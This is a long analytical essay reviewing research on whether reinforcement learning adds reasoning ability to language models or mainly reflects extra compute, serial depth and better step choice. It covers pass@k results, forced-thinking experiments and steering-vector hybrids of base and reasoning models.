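The compute cost is high. A rewrite replaces half of the text so far on average, so with $n$ blocks and $N$ rewrites per block, the rewrites alone take about

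$$\frac{N(n+1)}{4}$$

times as many tokens as one plain sample. For 16 blocks and 10 rewrites per block, that is a factor of about 43. The rewrites also have to happen one after another. At equal compute, the GRPO model could vote over some 40 samples of its own, if its answers are about as long.

On MATH-500, extra compute and a good rule can improve a small base model about as much as a modest amount of reinforcement learning does. This is some of the best evidence for the compute explanation, though the rule had to be more sophisticated than voting. It is less clear that the method works on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests it on AIME with Qwen3-4B-Base, using those 16 blocks and 10 rewrites. In the table, greedy decoding means always taking the most probable next token.

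| Problems | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Karan and Du's sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| AIME 2022–2024 (90 problems) | 11.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The sampler did no better than greedy decoding, which uses only as much compute as a single sample. It also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is highly probable under a language model, so a method that searches for probable text can end up producing it. High probability may also be a poor proxy for correctness on hard problems.

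Better versions of the sampler may exist. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title as Karan and Du's paper, starts its rewrites where the model is uncertain about the next token instead of at random points, and reports better results. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) also concentrates rewrites at uncertain points, and describes another approach that avoids repeated rewriting.

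### Base models at large k

With enough attempts and a perfect checker, a base model can overtake the model trained from it. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that the trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but their lead disappeared as the number of attempts grew, and in some cases the base models passed them. They concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and doesn't add new ones.

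A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@64 is 50%, compared with 96% for the base model. The base model has the higher pass@k from 14 samples onward.

The size of the effect depends on the model and the training method. In *ReCo*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured pass@64 on five mathematics benchmarks before and after ordinary GRPO. They also tested their own variant, which gives less weight to responses the model already produces often and more to tokens where the choice is still open.

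| Model | Base | Ordinary GRPO | ReCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.5% | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.4% | 69.0% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.7% | 46.2% | 57.5% |

Ordinary GRPO left the two Qwen models slightly above their base models on average, but left Llama far below its base model. ReCo beat GRPO on all three, so at least part of the loss comes from GRPO and isn't inherent to reinforcement learning.

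One objection to Yue and colleagues is that pass@k checks only the final answer, which can be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have about a 23% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 256 tries. If it could narrow the possibilities to 100 equally likely numbers, the chance would rise to 92%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, 16 random guesses include the right one 99% of the time. A base model with varied answers gets more of these lucky hits than a trained model that keeps giving the same answer. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, mention work by Wen and colleagues that judges the reasoning as well as the answer and, by doing so, reaches a more favourable view of reinforcement learning.

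"Can't solve" also has no clear meaning for a language model. Unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens, every possible text has a nonzero probability, so every model would solve every problem given unlimited tries. If a model fails 256 times in a row, we can say with 95% confidence only that its chance of success per try is below about 1.2%. After training, the models in Yang and colleagues' study of factual questions correctly answered 6 to 13% of the test questions for which 128 earlier samples had contained no right answer. Those answers were presumably too rare before training to appear in 128 samples.

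Cai and colleagues tried to raise the large-$k$ score. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, so they first used 256 samples per problem to find problems at the edge of the model's ability. They then trained the model on a few dozen of a teacher model's worked solutions to such problems and ran GRPO. They repeated this cycle three times for each of five models. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5.

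The improvement didn't come from reinforcement learning alone, since the teacher's solutions added outside information. Some scores are also odd. One of the five starting models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, is a reasoning model, yet it scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and only 16.7% with 256. R1 scored 79.8% on the same exam with a single sample. A tight token limit could produce scores this low, and training that shortened the answers would then look like new ability. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the published percentages imply that 53 problems were unsolved before training, but a separate count gives 86. The result is a reason to doubt that the base model sets the limit on what training can achieve, but it needs to be replicated.

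### Tool use and chained searches

In all of these tests the model works alone. A model that can search for information faces a further limit, because it may need the result of one search to write the next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that reinforcement learning does add new abilities here. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds when each attempt may use up to $T$ rounds of search. They estimate it from $n$ attempts, $c_T$ of them successful, as

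$$\text{PASS@}(k,T) = 1 - \binom{n-c_T}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With $n = k = 64$, this is 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 if none does.

Zhai and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already had general training in following instructions, and made two further versions using the same 200 training questions. They trained one with GRPO, rewarding correct answers, and the other with supervised learning on example searches that they built from the known evidence. They tested all three models on 100 problems of each of three kinds: mathematics without search, which neither new version had trained on; comparison questions, which need two independent searches; and chained questions, where one search depends on the result of another. For example, the model must find a film's director before it can look up the director's nationality. Each of the comparison and chained questions came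 with ten paragraphs to search, two of them relevant.

| Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | Base | Supervised | RL | Only RL, not base | Only base, not RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two chained searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the chained questions, the base model scored slightly higher with a single attempt (36.3% against 33.5%). The RL model overtook it at about four attempts and had solved four more problems than the base model at 64 attempts. Zhai and colleagues emphasize that this is the reverse of the pattern Yue and colleagues found, and conclude that reinforcement learning taught the model to solve problems that the base model could not.

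The evidence for this is weak. The two models disagree on only six chained questions, which split five to one. If each disagreement were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least that uneven would happen 22% of the time. Chance could also produce the disagreements themselves. If both models solve a question 2% of the time, each has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, and they will disagree on about 40% of such questions. Fifteen of these questions would produce about six disagreements. The two models also disagreed on six of the mathematics problems, where the training should have made no difference.

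Other figures from the study are consistent with this. With limits of two, three and five rounds, the RL model solved 80, 78 and 81 chained questions, so the count varies by a few problems for no obvious reason. At a checkpoint 150 training steps earlier, it solved 78, one more than the base model. Independent searches gave the same five-to-one split as chained searches. Pooling the two kinds gives ten to two, which chance would produce about 4% of the time. That is moderate evidence that the training helped with search in general, though the pooling was an afterthought.

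The gap between the RL model and the supervised one is better supported. Among the chained questions, nine were ones only the RL model could solve and one was a question only the supervised model could solve, a split that would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Both models were trained on the same questions, so Zhai and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models learned. But the supervised model learned from searches written to a fixed template, and its own searches became much less varied, averaging 15 different search sequences per question against 45 for the RL model. This lack of variety is especially harmful when a model gets 64 attempts. The supervised model might have done better with more natural examples.

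Single attempts at the comparison questions are more interesting as evidence of learned control. When the limit rose from two rounds to five, the base model's accuracy fell from 31.6% to 18.6%, while the RL model's fell only from 29.9% to 27.8%. The base model may keep searching after it has what it needs. If so, the training corrected this habit by teaching the model when to stop. Pass@64 doesn't show this difference, because with 64 attempts the base model solved 82 questions under either limit.

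### What is reachable and what a system delivers

A working system needs a real checker in place of the perfect one that pass@k assumes, and even a fairly good one can fall far short. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, and the system returns the first answer it accepts. If each sample is right with probability $p$, the returned answer is right with probability

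$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

A base model that answers correctly with probability $p = 0.05$ per sample has a 96% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 64 samples (pass@64). But if a checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers selects the final answer, the system is right only 51% of the time, and drawing more samples doesn't help. With the same checker, a trained model with $p = 0.6$ is right 97% of the time. The base model would match that only if the checker accepted fewer than two in a thousand wrong answers.

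Such checkers exist for some tasks. A proof assistant can verify a formal proof, a simulator can check the moves of a puzzle, and a thorough set of tests is nearly as reliable for many programs. On these tasks, sampling a base model many times is a real alternative to reasoning training, though its compute budget should include the compute used for checking. Most questions people ask have no such checker, so the user gets one answer or the result of a vote.

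A high pass@k for the base model therefore supports only part of the compute explanation, because it shows that extra samples can produce right answers but not that compute alone can identify them. In Yang and colleagues' factual tests, the trained model did as well with one or two attempts as the base model did with 16 to 32, even though the base model's score was calculated as if a perfect checker chose among its attempts.

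## Whether longer serial computation is enough by itself

A reasoning model may beat voting over independent samples only because each step of its trace builds on earlier steps, while the samples can't use one another's results. If so, a fixed serial procedure with as many dependent steps would do as well. If it does worse, training must add something else, such as more accurate steps or better choices about which steps to take.

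### How writing tokens adds depth

Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what lower layers computed for the same token and for earlier ones, but not what higher layers computed. A model with 36 layers therefore performs at most 36 layer computations in sequence before it produces a token, however long the question is. Generating more tokens allows longer sequences, because each token becomes input to the first layer when the model computes the next one. The last token of a 1,000-token trace can depend on a sequence of 36,000 layer computations, and the last token of a 32,000-token trace on more than a million. Thirty-two separate 1,000-token traces contain as many tokens as the longer trace, but each is still limited to a sequence of 36,000.

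Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, identify which problems the extra depth lets a transformer solve. A transformer that must answer immediately can solve only problems in TC0, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows. If the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the input length, the transformer can also simulate any finite-state machine. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial of the input length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

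Suppose someone repeatedly swaps pairs among five cups, and we ask a model for their final order. Theorists generally believe that if the model answers immediately, no fixed number of layers is enough for every number of swaps. A model that writes down the order after each swap needs only one easy step at a time. Voting over immediate guesses wouldn't replace this, because a model that has lost track of the cups is guessing among 120 possible orders.

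These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with suitable weights. They don't guarantee that training finds those weights or establish whether a typical AIME problem needs great depth.

When a problem does need depth, one long chain of thought can replace a very large number of short ones. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri et al., 2025) shows this for deciding whether a path connects two points of a graph. On some kinds of graph, one long chain is worth exponentially many short ones. In a simplified version, the route to a goal passes 20 forks, and one of the two branches at each fork is a dead end. A short attempt that can only guess at each fork succeeds once in $2^{20}$ (about a million) tries. A long attempt can go back from each dead end and take the other branch, so it explores only 30 branches on average.

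The long attempt does well here partly because it reacts to dead ends. But a simple hand-written rule, "when stuck, return to the last fork", is enough for that, so the example favours serial computation without showing that a model has to learn how to direct it.

### Tokens without content

If any extra computation were enough, meaningless tokens would help as much as a chain of thought. When a model has to produce 100 dots before its answer, the network runs 100 more times, but the dots are the same whatever it computes, so they carry no results from the last layer back to the first. Such filler tokens let the network do more computation in parallel but don't add serial depth.

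In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) found that this extra room can be useful. One of their tasks was to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A list of 12 numbers contains 220 possible triples, which a network can check separately. With dots, small transformers learned to solve problems of this kind that they couldn't solve when answering at once. However, they learned to use the dots only from specially designed training examples.

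Language models released before 2024 showed no benefit from filler tokens, but some later ones do benefit. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition math problems, which it had to answer without any written reasoning. Adding filler before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%, and repeating the problem several times had a similar effect.

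Extra compute helps a recent model even when the added tokens carry no content, which supports the simplest form of the compute explanation. But the effect is small compared with the 62 points that R1-Zero gained on harder problems during training, so most of the benefit of a trace must come from what its tokens contain.

### Following a plan that someone else supplies

The best evidence for serial depth comes from a task that specifies the steps, so the model only has to carry them out. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, followed by a list of words that served as the plan. The model had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total.

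Even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't add the numbers for more than six words with 80% accuracy when they had to answer immediately. Writing out the steps raised the limit significantly, and the limit was higher still for models with reasoning training, at over 100 words for R1 and 2,176 for OpenAI's GPT-5.

Sinha and colleagues then compared serial and parallel computation at an equal number of tokens. They used Gemma 3 12B, a Google model without a thinking mode, with two words in each turn. In one condition, the model wrote a chain of thought. In the other, it used the same number of tokens to generate many direct answers, and a vote among them determined the final answer. Voting did only slightly better than a single direct answer and much worse than the chain of thought. Learned control can't explain the difference, because both conditions used the same weights and neither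 required the model to decide what to do next.

The theory of TC0 doesn't fully explain it either. Adding a list of numbers is in TC0, so a transformer could in principle do it without written steps, but trained models evidently do much less in one run of the network than the theory allows. Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which theorists believe are outside TC0 in general, and found that the models couldn't multiply even two matrices without written steps. Two matrices are far too few for the theoretical limit to matter, so this failure also reflects what the models have learned to do.

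Serial computation also needs reliable steps. If each step is right with probability $p$, and the model never corrects an error, a run of $t$ steps succeeds with probability $p^t$. The longest run that succeeds with probability $s$ is therefore

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

At 99% accuracy per step, a model completes about 69 steps without an error half the time. At 99.9%, it completes about 693. By the same formula, R1's 80% accuracy over 100 steps corresponds to one error in about 450 steps, and GPT-5's 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps corresponds to one in about 10,000. On this task, the better model can use a longer trace because its steps are more accurate. More accurate steps could therefore explain why a reasoning model beats a fixed serial procedure, even if the model chooses its steps no better.

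Earlier errors make later ones more likely, whereas the formula assumes that errors are independent. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models answering without thinking made more mistakes on the hundredth turn. Even models with over 200 billion parameters did so, though they were nearly perfect on that turn when the record was correct. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning.

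Qwen3 models with thinking switched on didn't show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern of errors. But the thinking models also didn't have their earlier traces in context, and removing old turns from the context reduced the effect in a model without thinking too. Removing old turns works here because the model needs only the latest total from them. On other tasks, a procedure that makes a model reread its own mistakes could harm its performance.

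### Refinement against voting

The running-sum task is artificial, and voting often works well in mathematics. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) compared serial and parallel reasoning on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. They gave five open models three, six or nine steps of up to 4,096 tokens each. In the parallel version, every step was an independent attempt. In the serial version, each step after the first gave the model its earlier reasoning and asked it to look for gaps and errors. Both versions combined the resulting answers by a vote.

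The serial version scored higher in 43 of the 45 settings, or 95.6%, with one tie and one narrow loss. The largest lead was 46.7 points, for Qwen3-235B on AIME 2025 with six steps. Averaging the leads shows how much they vary:

| Models | Average lead on AIME | Average lead on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen3 models | 32 points | 8 points |
| Two gpt-oss models and Kimi K2 | 9 points | 2 points |

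The token limit may explain part of this pattern. R1 wrote nearly 8,800 thinking tokens on a typical competition problem, so 4,096 may be too few for many AIME problems. A parallel attempt that runs out of tokens is lost, whereas the next serial step can continue from where the last one stopped. The serial version could therefore do better because the longer trace lets it finish, not because it reviews earlier work. A voting rule that gave the most weight to early steps was among the best in only 17% of the serial settings, so later answers were usually better, but this is consistent with both explanations.

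We can't tell from the published figures which reason matters more. One set of efficiency figures implies that six serial steps used only about 4,250 tokens in total, which would mean truncation was rare. But those figures correspond to an average accuracy of 58.7%, while the main results for six steps average 69.4%. Results for single models also conflict. With six serial steps, gpt-oss-20b scores 60.0% on AIME 2025 in the main results but at most 50.0% in a breakdown by voting rule.

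The 43 wins are also weaker evidence than the count suggests, because five of them depend on one AIME problem each and the 45 settings reuse the same five models and three sets of questions. I trust the direction of the result more than its size. The result is also weak evidence about base models, since the gpt-oss models already have reasoning training.

A larger experiment from ByteDance and several universities found a smaller lead. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-billion-parameter model on competitive programming and tested it on 456 hard problems. The model wrote a program and checked it eight times. If any check rejected the program, the model revised it in response to one rejection chosen at random. This continued until all eight checks accepted the program, for up to 16 rounds.

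A single attempt used about 60,000 tokens and solved 34% of the problems. At 160,000 tokens, serial revision solved about 49%, while independent attempts, with the checks used to choose among the finished programs, solved about 45%. Serial revision beat independent attempts at every budget, but it levelled off at 55% at about 500,000 tokens. Running 16 such series in parallel still raised the score to 61%, using 7.6 million tokens per problem.

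Both versions had access to the model's own checks, so the four-point lead at 160,000 tokens comes mostly from using criticisms to repair programs instead of only to rank them. The procedure follows a hand-written rule, which is adaptive because the next step depends on the checks. It also relies on a model that had learned to check programs through reinforcement learning and whose verdicts were right about 89% of the time after that training.

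Training for the whole loop made little difference at the largest budget. A version that had learned to write and check programs separately scored 60%, only one point lower. Once a model has the component skills, a hand-written rule seems able to combine them well, at least on these problems.

### Forcing a trace to go on

A simpler way to lengthen a trace is to prevent the model from ending it. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, did this with three small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, adding "Wait" each time the model tried to stop thinking. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave these results on grade-school mathematics:

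| Procedure | Thinking tokens per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thinking | 385 | 82.2% |
| Forced extension, best length | 1,100 | 87.3% |
| Forced extension, longest | 15,980 | 70.3% |
| Independent traces with a vote | 16,000 | about 92% |

Forcing the models to think longer raised accuracy at first, then lowered it below where it started. On MATH-500, the smallest model's accuracy rose about 1.5 points from 83.2% when its average trace grew from 2,657 to 4,983 tokens, but fell to 78.3% by 16,109 tokens. The other models and benchmarks showed the same rise and fall.

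Ghosal and colleagues explain the pattern by the spread of the model's answers. In their simplified picture, answers lie on a line and follow a bell curve, and the reward follows another. If $d$ is the distance between the centres of the two curves and $V$ is the sum of their variances, the expected reward is

$$\frac{e^{-d^2/(2V)}}{\sqrt{2\pi V}}.$$

More spread in the answers raises $V$. If the answers cluster in the wrong place, raising $V$ helps until it equals $d^2$ and hurts beyond that point. The model's final answers became more varied as the program forced it to continue. On the grade-school problems, their entropy, a measure of this variety, rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the token count grew from 385 to 6,136.

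The early rise in accuracy from 82.2% to 87.3% is a real improvement, whatever caused it, because accuracy here is the average chance of a right answer. Ghosal and colleagues go too far in concluding that it is largely an illusion. The picture of answers on a line also fits mathematics poorly, since an answer close to the right one gets no credit. The entropy measurements show that forced thinking makes the answers less stable, but not why.

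The comparison with voting is also weaker evidence against serial computation than it seems, because it compares natural stopping with forced continuation as much as it compares parallel with serial computation. A problem that the model normally finishes in 385 tokens doesn't need a 16,000-token trace. The same number of tokens covers about 41 ordinary traces, each ending where the model would normally stop. The single long trace continues only because the experiment repeatedly overrides the model's attempts to stop.

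### Fresh attempts and forced extensions

The conflicting results make more sense given what each new stretch of computation starts from. A fresh attempt starts from the question alone, so it can take a different approach, and an error in one attempt doesn't spread to the next. A forced extension starts from text that has already reached an answer, and a likely continuation confirms that answer. Sharma and Chopra's refinement steps also include the old reasoning, but add a request to review it. Zhang and colleagues go further and supply a specific criticism of the old attempt.

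Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, measured what models do after a forced "Wait" on AIME 2024. The table shows accuracy before and after each added "Wait", and the share of answers that the first one left unchanged.

| Model | No "Wait" | One | Two | Answers unchanged by the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
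| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

Much of the extra text was repetition. After the second "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 86.7% of the time, often after writing that it would check its work. Raising the temperature made the text more varied but made most models much less accurate. When models changed their answers, they sometimes alternated between right and wrong ones, so a user without a way to check the answers wouldn't know when to stop.

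Wu let nearly all the models finish their first solution before adding "Wait". If Sharma and Chopra's token limit cut off many first attempts, that would help explain why continuing was so much more useful in their experiment. Sharma and Chopra also used newer models and prompts that asked for a review, so the two studies differ in several ways.

Wu also questions the earlier evidence for forced thinking, which showed the accuracy of a model called s1 rising smoothly as it thought for longer. Wu found that most of this curve came from cutting traces short. As the length limit falls, the model has to guess on more problems, so its accuracy falls too. Models not trained on long traces produced the same kind of curve. Such a curve measures how much accuracy a model loses when it has to stop early, so it can't be used to estimate what the model would gain by thinking beyond its normal length.

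Wu contrasts forced thinking with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to write longer traces during reinforcement learning and rose above its earlier peak. The contrast is a fair criticism of forced thinking, but R1-Zero's training curves don't show what caused its improvement.

### The same weights without the thinking

If long serial traces explained the whole advantage of reasoning models, skipping them should remove it. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by prefilling its thinking section with a sentence stating that the thinking was finished. The model then wrote out a solution directly. Writing the solution still involves serial steps, but not the long search that usually comes first.

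With a limit of about 700 tokens, skipping the thinking raised accuracy from 28.9% to 51.3% on AMC 2023, a set of contest problems easier than AIME. Truncation probably accounts for much of this gain. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking did better on a single attempt, but skipping it gave higher pass@k for k ≥ 2.

The advantage was smaller with an ordinary majority vote. With attempts of up to 3,500 tokens, skipping the thinking scored 46.7% on AIME 2024, against 43.3% with thinking, and 33.3% against 30.0% on AIME 2025, a difference of one problem each year. The result was stronger on two formal theorem-proving benchmarks, where skipping the thinking did about as well at every $k$ with less than a third of the tokens. On programming problems, skipping the thinking was worse for single attempts, even with a small budget.

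Many short solutions can sometimes replace one long search if they come from a model with reasoning training. On AIME and the programming problems, Ma and colleagues found that even when the trained model skipped the thinking, it scored well above Qwen-32B-Instruct, which has the same architecture but no such training. The trained model may still have written longer solutions, but at least some of the improvement seems to come from better steps, since it doesn't depend on the long trace.

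### When backtracking beats sampling

Whether serial search justifies the tokens it uses also depends on the problem. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin et al., 2025) compared two kinds of model on two puzzles at equal compute. One kind learned from written searches that include dead ends and returns to earlier points. The other learned to write solutions directly, and the researchers sampled it many times and kept the best solution.

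The puzzles were Sudoku and Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Backtracking did better on Sudoku, and parallel sampling did better on Countdown. This may be because a Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes only three operations, so a complete guess has a reasonable chance of success, while a Sudoku can have dozens of empty cells, and one early mistake ruins the rest.

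Qin and colleagues identify two further problems with backtracking. Training a model on a fixed style of search can lock it into an inefficient strategy and make it less likely to do part of the reasoning without writing it down. A fixed serial procedure can therefore waste tokens even on a problem that requires search.

Reinforcement learning greatly improved the models that could backtrack, while the direct models had limited and mixed gains. This is modest evidence for the agency explanation, because a long serial search became more valuable once training could change how the model conducted it. But the models were small, the puzzles were narrow, and the training may also have made individual steps more accurate.

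### How much of the gain a fixed serial procedure can claim

When the steps are known in advance, serial computation and accurate steps can explain the whole advantage over voting. The running-sum task is the clearest case, because the model doesn't have to choose what to compute next, so learned control has no role.

On hard mathematics, the fixed procedures tried so far recover much less. Two additions of "Wait" raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 13.3% to 15.6%, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model of the same size and family, scored 77.8%. The forced steps therefore closed

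$$\frac{15.6-13.3}{77.8-13.3} \approx 4\%$$

of the gap. This probably understates what serial computation can do, because two additions take far fewer tokens than a long reasoning trace, and repeating "Wait" is a poor procedure.

A better one is the loop in *Reasoning Cache*, which combines features of a fresh attempt and a continuation. The model reasons for a while, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, and discards the full trace. It then starts again with only the question and the summary. This lets the model keep the results of its earlier work without having to continue from thousands of tokens of its own text.

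This loop kept improving a 4-billion-parameter general model as its budget grew well beyond 16,000 tokens, and it worked better than asking the model to verify or refine its own answers. Training the model to reason from its summaries improved it substantially further. On problems from a 2025 university-run math tournament, the trained version rose from 40% at 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% at 512,000, and overtook both the untrained model using the same loop and a specialized reasoning model of the same size. The loop therefore accounts for a real part of the gain, but the untrained model couldn't get the full benefit from it.

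A serial procedure also seems to account for a smaller share of the gain on harder problems. Karan and Du's sampler, which also works in series, nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH-500 but, with another small base model, did no better than greedy decoding on AIME. None of these experiments combined a large base model with a good serial procedure and the full budget of a reasoning model, so the share on hard problems could be well above 4%, but it would have to be many times larger than that for serial depth to explain most of the gain.

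## Whether the choice of the next reasoning step carries the gain

Fixed serial procedures have recovered little of the gain on hard mathematics, which leaves more accurate steps and better choices of step to explain the rest. One way to separate these two explanations is to have a reasoning model choose each step and a base model carry it out. If the base model then does nearly as well as the reasoning model, it could already carry out the steps and mainly lacked the ability to choose them.

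Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built such a hybrid.

### Building the hybrid

Their method works on activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer of a network to the next. Adding a suitable list, called a steering vector, to the activations pushes a model towards a particular kind of behaviour. The same group's earlier paper, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), found a steering vector for backtracking in models distilled from R1. Adding it made the models give up on an approach more often, and subtracting it made them do so less often.

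The hybrid takes three stages to build:

1. **Find the types of step.** The researchers took about 430,000 sentences from a reasoning model's traces and averaged the activations within each sentence. A small network called a sparse autoencoder sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 types, depending on the model, and a language model named each type after reading examples. "Problem Decomposition" and "Performing Calculations" are two of them.
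2. **Learn a vector for each type.** The base model reads the reasoning model's traces, and a program marks each position where the base model would have written a different token. The reasoning model's activations give the type of step at that position. Training then looks for a vector for each type that makes the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's token. The base model's weights stay fixed.
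3. **Combine the two models.** The base model answers a new question while the reasoning model reads along. Where both would write the same next token, the base model writes it. Where they disagree, the reasoning model's activations select a type of step, and the program adds the vector for that type to the base model's activations.

If $h$ is the base model's activation and $c$ the selected type, the program replaces $h$ with

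$$h' = h + \alpha(h,c)\,v_c,$$

where $v_c$ is the vector for that type. A second small network sets the strength $\alpha$ from the base model's own activations. The base model still writes every token, so it has to do the algebra and arithmetic itself.

With $A_H$ for the hybrid's accuracy, the share of the gap that it closes is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_H - A_0}{A_R - A_0}.$$

### How much of the gap closed

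Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models come from Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), a project that applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Another four are distillations of R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had supervised training on worked reasoning, then reinforcement learning.

On grade-school problems, MATH-500 and another 1,000 MATH problems, the ORZ hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average, with only 5 to 12% of tokens steered. For the distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11%. The published scores match that figure only if QwQ-32B is counted as a distilled model. Without it, the other four average about 8.5%.

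Three of the pairs share the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them easy to compare. These are their results on MATH-500:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

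The ORZ-32B hybrid gained 20.7 of a possible 34.7 points. One problem that the base model got wrong was to find the largest possible value of $|a|+|b|+|c|$ when $ax^2+bx+c$ stays between −1 and 1 for every $x$ from 0 to 1. The hybrid first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and went back to try specific values. With $a=8$, $b=-8$ and $c=1$, it got the right answer, 17.

The smaller models raise the 76% average considerably. ORZ-0.5B's hybrid recovered 95% of its gap on MATH-500, but that gap was only 9.3 points. On the two sets of MATH problems, the hybrids for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models recovered 49% to 60% of their gaps. About half of what training added to these larger models is therefore still unexplained. It could come from more accurate steps, or from choices too fine for a handful of vectors to express.

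Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already carry out, whereas distillation teaches new kinds of step. The first conclusion is hard to extend to other reasoning models, because QwQ-32B also had reinforcement learning but its hybrid did no better than those of the distilled models. R1 itself had both kinds of training, so the 76% may not apply to it.

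Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models might also reflect a failure to find good vectors. Some of the distilled models' scores also look too high. The smallest model scored 93.4% on MATH-500 with a limit of 2,048 tokens, but in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments it scored 83.2% with an average trace of 2,657 tokens. Using the lower score would raise this pair's recovery from 6% to about 10%, which would still be lower than the ORZ models' recovery.

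### Removing one ingredient at a time

Pushing the base model in any direction might have helped it, for instance by making it write more. Venhoff and colleagues tested this with ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B. The full hybrid for each model recovered about 77% of the gap across MATH-500 and the grade-school problems.

Replacing the learned vectors with random ones of the same size made the hybrids worse than the base models, with recoveries of −28% and −13%. When the program kept the learned vectors but picked the type of step at random, recovery fell to between 20% and 28%. When it steered at random positions, recovery was −8% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger one.

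The random-type result comes closest to directly measuring what choosing the step contributes. That test differed from the full hybrid only in picking the type of step at random, and recovery fell by 49 to 57 percentage points. This drop probably overstates the value of a good choice, because a push towards the wrong type of step can do harm. Compute per token can't explain the drop, because the hybrids need roughly the same amount whichever type the program picks.

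But random choice is a weak baseline. Venhoff and colleagues didn't test a hand-written rule, such as applying the same vectors in a fixed order of planning, calculating and checking, so the result doesn't show that the control has to be learned.

### What the reasoning model still supplies

The experiment's biggest weakness is that the reasoning model runs alongside the base model and signals every disagreement. Suppose the base model is about to write that 7 × 8 is 54, and the reasoning model would write 56. The program doesn't pass on the 56, but it intervenes at that token, and moving the base model off its first choice may be enough to correct the mistake. The reasoning model would then be helping to carry out a step, which the hybrid is supposed to leave to the base model.

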